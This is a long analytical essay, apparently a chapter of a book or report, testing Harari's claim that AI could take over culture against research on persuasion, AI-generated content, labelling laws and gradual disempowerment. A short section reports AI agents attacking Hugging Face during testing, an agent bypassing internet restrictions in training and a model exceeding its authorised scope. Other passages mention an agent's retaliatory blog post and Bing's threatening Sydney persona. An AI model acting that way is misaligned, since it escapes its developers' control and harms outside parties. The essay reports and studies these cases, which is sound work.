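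The more recent *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. If someone rewired a heater to blow cold air, an ordinary thermostat would still turn it on whenever the room got cold. A person would soon stop doing so, so only the person counts as an agent under this definition.

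A *chatbot* does moderately well on Dennett's test. A user who assumes that it aims to be helpful can predict a good deal about its next answer. Predictions are less reliable across conversations, since the same model may defend opposite opinions to two different people. The result of the other test differs between training and use. If raters had preferred rude answers, training would have produced a rude chatbot, so the effects of its answers influenced its behaviour during training. After training, it learns what a user does with an answer only if she tells it.

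A *long-running AI agent* is a stronger candidate on both tests. MJ Rathbun was trying to get code accepted and had instructions not to back down. Anyone who knew this could have predicted trouble when Shambaugh refused, though perhaps not a blog post about prejudice. The agent with the political blog receives the blog's visitor figures, so it would probably choose another subject if articles about bus lanes drove readers away.

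A corporation passes this test too. When a government taxes sugar, we can expect a drinks company to use less of it. Humans cast every vote and sign every document, but the company may still do something that most of them oppose. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain how in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose three directors agree to build a factory only if demand is strong and the land is suitable.

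| | Is demand strong? | Is the land suitable? | Should the company build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three directors vote on each condition and follow the results, the company builds a factory that two of them oppose. In a sense, the decision belongs to the company but not to most of its directors, even though only the directors took part.

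A *market* is the hardest case. When newspapers write that the market wants lower interest rates, the aims of individual traders usually explain just as much. Kenton's test gives a clearer answer, because a market doesn't switch to another way of balancing supply and demand when rising prices fail to do it. Normally a rising price discourages buyers, which brings demand back into line with supply. In a bubble it attracts buyers who hope to sell at an even higher price, so the price keeps rising, much as the thermostat keeps turning on a heater that blows cold air. In a 2010 essay that Farrell quotes, Shalizi rejected "agenda" and "purpose" as too human to describe the tendency of markets and bureaucracies to expand, and settled for "drive".

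By these tests, the cultural-technology view fits a plain chatbot fairly well but doesn't fit a long-running AI agent. Harari can fairly call the latter an "agent". But corporations are agents too, and they have owners, directors and regulators, so we can't tell from the word alone who has control.

### Pauses and a shelved release

Several events in 2026 tested whether AI companies were still in control. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its test agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Both the paused training and the delayed run involved reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several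 weeks.

In September another OpenAI agent bypassed a restriction on internet access during training. The company stopped that run and said it would suspend all other training of its most capable models, as well as other work in which those models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

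People who regard AI as a tool can fairly claim that humans made all these decisions and that no model overruled them. The shelved release is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. A company tested a product, found it unreliable and did not sell it, despite strong commercial reasons to do so.

Harari can fairly point to the reason for the decision, which was that AI had exceeded its authority, something a knife can't do. The companies were also reacting to events they had failed to prevent, and the September incident happened after OpenAI had paused once and tightened its controls. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on early testing, but it was no safeguard in July, when the agents attacked a real company during a test.

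Neither side can conclude much more from these cases. If an agent exceeds its instructions and its developer then stops it, the agent has not taken control of anything. But the pauses show only that two companies could stop models on computers they controlled, once they had noticed a problem and were willing to accept a delay. OpenAI could not have paused an open model like the one behind Truth Terminal, which anyone can download and run. We also can't infer from pauses lasting weeks what a company would do if stopping meant permanently losing its lead to a rival.

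### Constraint without an agent

Even if the tool view is right and no AI system ever becomes an agent, people could still lose control of collective affairs, because systems that are not agents already constrain people a great deal. A steelworker can lose her job when the price of steel falls without anyone wanting that result, and she has no one to negotiate the price with. A refugee whose history fits none of the boxes on a form may be refused even if every clerk who handles the form sympathises with him.

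Farrell and Shalizi made this point in a 2023 Economist article. AI engineers had taken to calling language models "shoggoths", after the shapeless alien servants that rebel against their masters in a short novel by H. P. Lovecraft. Farrell and Shalizi replied that people have "lived among shoggoths for centuries", as Farrell recalls, and named the market system, bureaucracy and even electoral democracy. Their comparison is meant to make AI less exotic, but it also makes Harari's fear of incomprehensible institutions easier to believe. Like the Chicago farmers, people may know that a system is hurting them without being able to say how.

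Farrell and colleagues say that thinking of large models as cultural technologies makes their potential impact look larger. They also note that people have restrained such technologies before, using editors and libel laws for print, and deposit insurance and financial regulators for markets. These safeguards worked unevenly and required long effort from people inside and outside those industries.

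Those people could take for granted that even an impersonal market or ministry ran on human buyers, sellers and clerks, who could strike, leak documents or bend a rule for a hard case. If AI systems did most of that work, the market would still not be an agent, but the steelworker would find fewer people in it who could help her.

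## Does AI content reach people and change their minds?

The fourth premise is that AI content will reach people and change their minds. Even a fully independent AI agent has no influence over a country if nobody reads what it writes or if reading it changes nobody's mind. Harari's evidence for this premise in 2023, QAnon and one engineer's attachment to a chatbot, was thin. Researchers have since measured how much AI content there is, how much attention it gets and how far it changes opinions, and the supply has grown much faster than the audience.

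### A quarter of webpages

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates from a sample of more than 5 million pages that nearly 25 per cent of webpages contained some AI-generated text by August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. A page counts even if a person wrote most of it, so machines may have written much less than a quarter of the words.

All such figures depend on *detectors*, programs that estimate from the wording of a text whether a machine wrote it. A detector misses some AI text and flags some human text by mistake, so the share it reports is:

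share flagged = (AI share × detection rate) + (human share × false-alarm rate)

Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of AI articles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones. If it flags 9 per cent of a newspaper's articles, the true AI share is only about 4.7 per cent, and people wrote just over half of the flagged articles. If it wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of human articles, the true share would be about 9 per cent. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* uses several detectors and corrects its estimate for both kinds of error. The correction also allows for detectors that work better on some groups of pages than on others.

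The best figure for newspapers is older and relies on one commercial detector, Pangram. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used it to check 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram flagged about 9 per cent as partly or fully AI-generated. Its maker claims roughly one false alarm in 10,000 human-written documents. In a 2025 test at the University of Chicago, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas also found almost no false alarms on passages of medium length or longer. False alarms therefore probably explain little of the 9 per cent.

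Much of this content is in places few people look at. AI text is most common, and has grown fastest, on the pages least central to the web's network of links. It is rarer on government and university sites than on commercial ones. In newspapers, Pangram flagged it more often in small local papers and in articles about the weather or technology.

Opinion pages are the exception. Opinion pieces in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal were 6.4 times more likely to contain AI-generated text than news articles in the same papers, and many of the flagged pieces carried the names of prominent public figures. These pieces have an audience and the informal standing that makes people listen, as the Tony Blair example showed. But a politician who asks a model for an article on tariffs and publishes it under her name has directed the writing, so her article increases the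 share of text written by AI without reducing human dominance.

*DeGenTWeb* (2026) cites a 2025 report by Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, that 74 per cent of 900,000 new webpages included AI content. Only 2.5 per cent of the pages were entirely AI-generated. Ahrefs counted new pages, whereas the 25 per cent figure covers a web that still contains many older ones. This difference matters even more when measuring attention.

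### Half the uploads and a fiftieth of the plays

Streaming services count both the tracks they receive and how often people play them, so music is a good place to compare supply with attention. The French service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days, according to Wendel's company announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). These tracks get 1 to 3 per cent of streams.

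Most of those streams come from bots, not people. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that many services pay artists from a shared pool in proportion to their share of streams, so a fraudster can earn money by uploading thousands of songs and having bots play them. Deezer says that up to 85 per cent of streams of AI tracks were fraudulent in 2025. The figure for its whole catalogue was 8 per cent, according to Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*.

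From these shares it is possible to estimate how much attention an average AI track gets compared with an average human one. If AI makes up a share *a* of the tracks and a share *s* of the streams, then:

relative attention = [s ÷ (1 − s)] ÷ [a ÷ (1 − a)]

The answer depends heavily on which tracks are counted in *a*. Uploads are all new, while streams cover the whole catalogue, including songs that are decades old. A song uploaded today has had no time to find listeners, whether a human or an AI made it, so the proper comparison uses AI's share of the catalogue. Deezer's announcement doesn't give that share, but its rival Tidal has labelled about 27 million tracks as AI, or 6.3 per cent of its music, according to IBTimes UK's *Tidal To Block up to 85,000 Songs Daily* (2026). The table applies the formula to Deezer's streams, first with Deezer's own uploads and then with Tidal's catalogue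 share as a stand-in.

| AI share of tracks | AI share of streams | Plays per AI track for every 100 plays per human track |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (Deezer's uploads on a peak day) | 1–3% | 1–3 |
| 6.3% (Tidal's catalogue) | 1–3% | 15–46 |
| 6.3% (Tidal's catalogue) | 0.16–0.49% (fraudulent streams removed) | 2–7 |

The last row is the most informative, though it combines data from two companies and two years. Its figure is probably too low because it uses 85 per cent, Deezer's upper figure for fraud. Even if it is wrong by a factor of three, people play the average AI track far less often than the average human one. Tidal's data also suggest this, since 96 per cent of its labelled AI tracks had no streams in three months. However, many human tracks also go unplayed, and the report gives no figure for them.

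Deezer licenses its detector to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to report a high share of AI music. Tidal, which works with a different detection company, Ircam Amplify, found that 43 per cent of its deliveries over 90 days were fully AI-generated. That is close to the 44 per cent Deezer reported in April, which is some reassurance that Deezer's figure is not inflated.

The audience is also small partly because Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, so listeners mostly find them by searching or following a link. Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI* reports that Deezer also planned to delete AI tracks that nobody had streamed for six months. In terms of the middle version, AI has come close to matching humans in producing new recordings on these services, but people still select among them, partly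 by setting rules for what the recommendation software may offer.

Averages can hide a few successes, though. In November 2025 a song by Breaking Rust, an AI-generated country act, reached number one on Billboard's chart of country downloads, which at the time took only a few thousand sales. Many people also hear AI music without knowing it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reported that, in a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74 per cent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Yet of some 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, 57 per cent had at least one such track in their library. That figure includes people with only one AI track among hundreds, and people who switch services may not be typical listeners, but clearly many of them hadn't noticed.

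These counts leave out chatbot answers, the AI text that people are most likely to read. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week. An answer about immigration policy may never appear on a webpage, but the person who asked for it will probably read it. Chatbots used this way are close to the single AI adviser that Harari predicted in 2023. Persuasion therefore matters most in conversation, which is also where researchers have studied it most closely.

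### Out-arguing world champions

The largest experiments come from a group at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and several universities. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade people on 707 political issues, with 76,977 participants in all. The models' training and instructions mattered more than their size or whether they tailored messages to each person, the two factors many people had feared. Extra training for persuasion made a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and a better instruction up to 27 per cent. A check of 466,769 claims showed that the same methods also made the models less accurate.

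That study left open whether a skilled person could do better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. In the main experiments, a participant first rated her agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. The platform then connected her at random to a human persuader, an AI persuader or, as a control, an AI that chatted about a non-political topic. Nobody told her whether her partner was human. They exchanged typed messages for about 14 minutes, and then she rated the proposal again.

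The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could question the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, compared with the unpolitical chat |
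|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on which group the human belonged to.

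The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the experimenters held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. The total number of claims predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were wrong.

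This suggests that the AI's advantage came more from writing quickly and having ready access to information than from superhuman intelligence. The platform blocked copying and pasting to keep AI text out of the human conversations, so a campaign worker who could paste in prepared paragraphs might close some of the gap.

People can report a new opinion in a survey without giving anything up, so the last experiment measured donations. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control, talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

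The effects mostly wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again. In that group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a second donation some months later.

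A two-point shift would be enough to decide a close election, but only if a campaign could get most voters to chat about policy for 15 minutes, and these participants were paid to do so. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that how often people encounter a message usually matters more than how persuasive it is. Chatbots could be an exception, since many people already talk to one every day without being paid. No one yet knows whether the small lasting effects of many conversations add up or each new effect replaces the last.

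### Persuasion without a persuader

People set the goal in all of these conversations. The researchers chose the proposals, told the models which side to argue and instructed them to win by supplying facts. These were directed messages, as defined earlier, much like those a human campaign might send.

Part of the result also applies to undirected content. The participants didn't know who or what had chosen the message, so the same words should have persuaded them just as much if an agent had picked the cause by itself. But the experiments can't show that an undirected system would argue for the same thing each time. If a million agents each promoted whatever view their last few inputs suggested, many of their effects would cancel out. To change opinion across a whole society, AI systems would need to favor the same views in a great many conversations.

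Language models can shift people's opinions without anyone telling them to. Yujin Potter and colleagues, in *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), asked 935 registered American voters to discuss the presidential candidates with one of three language models. No one had instructed the models to favour either side, but when asked for a preference, they chose the Democrat. After five exchanges, the Democratic lead among the participants had grown from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. This is a before-and-after figure from a single session, and the later experiments suggest that most of the shift would fade. Still, it comes closest to measuring what Harari's argument requires, which is a common influence on opinion that no person chose. It also fits the studies of sameness, in which models from different companies kept giving the same few answers.

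### Finishing other people's sentences

A model can also influence people's opinions while helping them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had secretly set to favour one side. People with the assistant were more likely to argue for that side in their posts. They also moved towards it in a survey afterwards, and most had not noticed the slant.

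One explanation is that people accepted suggestions to save effort and then adjusted their opinions to match what they had written. Knowing about the assistant's bias doesn't seem to help much. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran similar experiments on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking, and found that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

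Participants in these experiments read the AI's suggestions a few words at a time, not as a finished piece of propaganda. They chose every sentence of the final post, so in that sense it was their own, and they could truthfully tell a publisher that a person had approved it. This complicates the definition of human dominance, because people still select what to publish, but the assistant determines which options they see first.

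Chatbots have also changed the words people use when no assistant is present. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysed transcripts of hundreds of thousands of academic talks and podcast episodes for *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Models' Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. They first identified words that ChatGPT adds when it polishes human writing, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "swift". After ChatGPT's release, speakers abruptly began to use these words more often. Some lecturers may have read from chatbot-edited scripts, but that is a less likely explanation for conversational podcasts.

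At Davos, Harari predicted that most of the words in our minds would soon originate in a machine. The spread of "delve", a word ChatGPT uses often, is far from enough to support that. The models learned this old English word from people, and someone who says it more often hasn't changed her mind about anything. People were also able to resist the influence once they noticed it. Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta found in *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) that "delve" became less frequent in the abstracts of scientific papers soon after people began to point it out as a sign of AI writing in early 2024. "Significant", which ChatGPT also uses often, kept spreading, perhaps because nobody found it suspicious.

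### The Olympics and the poetry test

Some people think that audiences will turn away from AI content because they care who made it. Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who interviewed Harari at Davos, told him that people still watch the Olympics, even though many animals and machines can outperform the athletes, because they value the competitors' training and humanity. Chess supports her argument, since crowds follow the world champion's games even though a free phone program can beat the champion.

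According to Digital Watch, Harari replied that thinking is different from running because people define themselves by it. That may explain why losing to a machine at thinking would hurt more, but it doesn't explain why audiences would prefer the machine. If anything, people who see thinking as the core of being human have more reason to seek out human thought.

A better reply is that readers, unlike spectators at the Olympics, often can't see whose work they are judging. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery tested this in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). They had ChatGPT imitate ten famous poets, including Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson. More than 1,600 people tried to tell the imitations from the poets' own work and were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, about 700 people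 rated the AI poems higher on most qualities, but rated any poem lower if they believed that an AI had written it.

The participants were not poetry experts, and Porter and Machery suspect they liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand. A specialist in Dickinson would surely have done better, but most people aren't specialists in most of what they read. People also struggle to identify AI music. In Deezer's 2025 survey, 97 per cent of people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human one. If passing meant identifying all three correctly, someone guessing at random on each song would have failed only 87.5 per cent of the time.

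People do prefer human work, but that preference depends on knowing which work is human. In the 2026 survey, 54 per cent thought it unacceptable for their favourite artist to make a full track with little human involvement, and 41 per cent of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, says listeners who like an AI song replay it like any other but feel "much less attachment to AI artists", according to The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand*.

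That could limit AI's cultural influence where attachment matters, as it does for a pop star or a prophet. It limits AI's influence less in politics and everyday advice. People reading an explanation of a tax proposal are rarely attached to its author, and they will judge it mainly by whether it seems informative. In the persuasion experiments, participants thought the AI made stronger arguments than the canvassers and was more empathetic.

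### Making machines identify themselves

If people can't tell AI from humans, an obvious remedy is to require AI systems to be identified as AI. In the 2023 essay, Harari defended his disclosure rule by arguing that democracy is a conversation, and that it ends if citizens cannot tell whether they are talking to a human. That May, Daniel Dennett made a similar proposal in The Atlantic, in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*. He wanted governments to treat making fake people as seriously as making fake money, with heavy penalties for companies as well as users. He also suggested watermarking AI output so that phones and computers could recognise it, much as many photocopiers recognise a pattern on banknotes and refuse to copy them.

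Lawmakers have since adopted milder versions of both ideas. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. It requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Companies whose systems generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output in a form that software can read, though lawmakers gave systems already on the market extra time to comply. Anyone who publishes a deepfake (a realistic fake image, recording or video) must disclose it. Publishers must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, with a large exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody takes editorial responsibility.

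The exception makes sense if the aim is to keep a human accountable. It also means many of the newspaper articles that Pangram flagged would need no label in Europe. American papers have had no duty to label AI content, and in a manual check of 200 flagged articles, 96.5 per cent of authors did not disclose any use of AI.

China's rules, in force since September 2025, require more of platforms. A company that generates content must add a visible or audible label, and a hidden one in the file's metadata, the technical information stored with it. Social media platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label. If they find none but detect other signs of AI, they must tell viewers that the content is suspected to be AI-generated. Users can still obtain unlabelled output if they accept responsibility for labelling it themselves. Hidden labels are also easy to lose, because a screenshot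 doesn't preserve an image's metadata and retyped text has none.

#### Do labels reduce influence?

Even a label that everyone sees may not do what Harari and Dennett want. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages shifted support by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone believed the label they saw, but the labels did not significantly change how much the messages persuaded them.

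Labels do affect trust in news. In a 2024 experiment with nearly 5,000 British and American participants, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. The two findings are compatible. Readers have to take a headline on trust, so its source matters a great deal, but they can find the reasons in an argument convincing whatever their source. If that is the explanation, disclosure will do more against fake reports than against persuasive chatbots. The chatbots are the greater worry for Harari's argument, since their users already know they are talking to an AI.

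Labels may do more good by helping platforms and their users filter content. In December 2026 Deezer planned to let users remove fully AI-generated songs from their search results. Tidal, which had already labelled such tracks and stopped paying royalties on them, was about to go further. Engadget's *Tidal is banning AI-generated music entirely* (2026) quotes Tidal's platform lead, Robert Anderson, as saying "Something more drastic needs to be done". From 9 December Tidal would delete about 29 million tracks and reject more than 80,000 new ones a day. Other services have been more cautious. YouTube Music labels songs made mainly with AI but doesn't let listeners hide them.

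These decisions are good evidence that humans can still keep AI content from an audience when a company controls access to that audience and can recognise the content. But they deal only with the extreme case. Tidal will still accept songs that musicians made with some help from AI, and Deezer's filter will not apply to them because, according to Lanternier, they are harder to detect. In the 2026 survey, 80 per cent of people wanted labels on these songs too. If most musicians and writers come to use AI for part of their work, nearly everything would carry such a label.

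A label showing that a machine produced the words would also leave out whether a person chose them, which matters most for human dominance. The politician's tariff article and a post by an agent whose owner was asleep would carry the same label.

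## How human influence over culture could be lost

People who have taken in AI content can still change their minds, and governments can still restrict it. According to the fifth premise, this will stop being true because people will permanently lose the influence that AI gains. Harari's legend about mercenaries and his remark about chickens don't explain how that would happen. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) offers a detailed explanation, arguing in six steps that people could permanently lose influence over their own societies without any AI system seizing power or planning to.

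1. Large systems such as the economy, culture and the state broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems in line on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems run on human work and thought.
3. If AI does that work instead, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
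4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If several systems drift at once, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the end perhaps unable to feed themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues use *alignment* to mean how far a system gives people what they want. *Implicit alignment* is the tendency of a social system to serve people because it needs their work and participation to function. An unelected king still can't let all his peasants starve, because they grow his food and serve in his army. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this dependence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

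The nearest thing to a test is the *rentier state*, which gets most of its income from oil or similar sources and needs little tax from its citizens. Governments of such states tend to be freer to ignore the public. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it has remained one. Institutions built while a state depended on its citizens can apparently survive for at least some decades after that dependence weakens.

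### Ideas need hosts

Kulveit and colleagues count beliefs, practices, values, art and media as culture, and treat them as variants that compete to be copied. A good recipe spreads because it feeds people, while a chain letter spreads by frightening them with threats of bad luck. Until now, both have needed people to remember them and pass them on.

Ideas have depended on people to spread them, which has limited the harm they can do. The Shakers, an American Christian sect, practised celibacy and so relied on converts and adopted children. They had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost died out. This limit is loose, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that ideologies have killed millions of people before collapsing. But a movement that destroyed its own followers would eventually have nobody left to spread it. If AI systems could write its texts, recruit for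 it and organise its work, the movement could outlast its human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues call AI the first technology that could gradually replace human thought in every role it plays in cultural evolution. Their claim resembles Harari's contrast between AI and the printing press, but it covers more than writing. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) had already described those roles with three terms from evolutionary theory. *Variation* is the existence of different ideas and practices in a population, *transmission* is their passage from one person to another, and *selection* is the process by which some become more common and others rarer. Between 1300 and 1600, for example, Chinese gunpowder added to variation in Europe, Gutenberg's press provided a new means of transmission, and selection changed as scholars and artists came to prefer classical models.

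Brinkmann and colleagues argue that machines now affect the variation, transmission and selection of culture all at once. AlphaGo added moves to the game of Go. A chatbot transmits culture when it explains the French Revolution to a student. A *recommender system*, the program that chooses which posts or films to show someone, selects a great deal but adds nothing new. They also point out that people select among machines, for example when they switch chatbots.

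### Facebook in Myanmar

Harari's main example of machine selection in *Nexus* is Facebook's ranking of posts written by people in Myanmar. In 2016 and 2017, Buddhist nationalists and members of the armed forces there used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Facebook's ranking program chose which posts to show each user. The company had set the program to increase engagement, which includes clicks, comments and shares, and hateful posts attracted a lot of it. Harari compares the program to a newspaper editor because it could have promoted cookery lessons or sermons on compassion instead. In August 2017, the army began a campaign of killing and burning that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh.

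A United Nations fact-finding mission reported on these events in 2018, and its findings support Harari only in part. It called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate", in a country where most users thought of Facebook as the internet, and criticised the company's response as slow and ineffective. But it did not claim to know how much violence the posts had caused, and asked for an independent investigation of that question. It also regretted that Facebook could not supply figures on hate speech in Myanmar. The more famous statement that social media had played a "determining role" came from the mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, speaking to reporters that March. Amnesty International went further in 2022, concluding that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified the hatred.

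The Myanmar case is good evidence that algorithms choosing what people see can matter even when humans wrote every word. It is weaker evidence that humans lost influence, because Facebook's managers chose engagement as the goal, and the UN mission held the army responsible for the violence and wanted its top generals investigated for genocide. People could also reverse the algorithms' choices, though not their effects. Facebook removed the army chief's account in August 2018, a year after the expulsions began.

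### A toy example of selection

A small calculation shows why selection matters so much. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose two ideas, A and B, spread in rounds. In each round, the number of copies of an idea is multiplied by

growth = w × (appeal to people) + (1 − w) × (appeal to machines)

where w is the share of the selecting that people do. An idea's appeal to machines is how readily AI systems repeat it, recommend it or build on it.

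| | Appeal to people | Appeal to machines | Growth when w = 0.9 | Growth when w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea A | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.16 | 0.96 |
| Idea B | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 1.04 |

When people do 90 per cent of the selecting, A spreads and B dies out. When they do 40 per cent, A shrinks by 4 per cent each round and B grows by 4 per cent. Over ten rounds, the ratio of B to A grows by a factor of (1.04 ÷ 0.96)¹⁰, or about 2.2, even though people like A as much as before.

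The formula leaves out who thought of A and B because control of a culture depends on who does most of the choosing. People could therefore keep control even if the culture were full of machine ideas, or lose it to machines even if every idea were human.

The result also depends on machines and people favouring different things. If AI systems favoured exactly what people favour, A would win at any value of w. When w is 0.4, B gains on A only if the machines' preference for B is more than two-thirds as strong as people's preference for A. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that human preferences shape how machine behaviour evolves, which should keep machine and human preferences fairly close. But they can diverge when developers measure human preferences badly. In Myanmar, Facebook's program showed people more of what they clicked on, though few of them can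 have wanted the outcome.

### What might appeal to machines

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to favour ideas that AI can easily understand and pass on. Their example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes threatening character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about it, and the posts and articles became training data for later models. Other companies' models could then play Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The character spread partly because models reproduce it so easily and partly because people found it funny or alarming. Companies now train their chatbots not to imitate it, so humans have also done much to decide whether it spreads.

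Groups of AI systems can also develop preferences that no developer gave them. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) examines how this happens with *conventions*, arbitrary habits that a whole group shares, such as shaking hands. The experiment used groups of 24 agents, all running the same language model. In each turn, the program picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its own last five turns, but nobody told it that it belonged to a group.

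At first the agents mostly failed to match. Then one letter became more common, and soon every agent chose it. This took about 15 rounds with three of the four models, and groups of 200 agents also settled on one letter.

Some letters won far more often than others, even in groups whose agents had shown no preference when tested alone. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a version with only two letters, Q and M. An agent running on the model Llama 3.1 chose each letter about half the time on its first turn. After failing with M and then with Q, it returned to M 85 per cent of the time, but after failing with Q and then with M, it returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Such small asymmetries add up as agents meet, so a developer who tested a single agent alone would miss the group's preference.

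The researchers also added agents that always chose the losing letter. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent can overturn a convention. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in that group of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents' behaviour was emergent. They object that the simulation's code limits an agent's options to the letter that last matched, which makes repetition trivial. They also suspect that the models were reproducing their training data. When they showed the rules to 14 models and asked what the setup resembled, most identified a coordination game and said that the best move after a match is to repeat the same choice.

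In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that repetition helps a pair but can hinder a group, because different pairs settle on different letters. When questioned, the models also assumed that they had only one opponent, so they were not following published results about groups. The reply is most convincing on the groups' preferences, since no textbook could have taught a model to prefer M to Q. The dispute matters less for Harari's argument than for social science, because even a convention that models had copied from old papers would be one that no person selected for them.

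Newer studies have gone beyond agreement on letters, but not as far as moral rules. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reviews several. One found that some 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a social network for AI agents, influenced one another and tended to connect with similar agents. In another, groups of agents got stuck in positions that went against their individual preferences. But *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a norm requires shared expectations, which researchers cannot confirm just by watching agents behave alike. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls simulations with language models "still unreliable" because the agents behave inconsistently. None of this work shows a convention passing from AI agents to human society.

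### Why people would hand culture over

People could let AI do their cultural work without being forced to. Kulveit and colleagues' first example is companionship. Most people don't have friends with unlimited patience and affection, and AI can supply a version of both at any hour. It can also offer tutoring and therapy to people who could never afford a human tutor or therapist. In art and journalism, AI work can spread without being better than human work, because it is cheap and can suit each person's taste.

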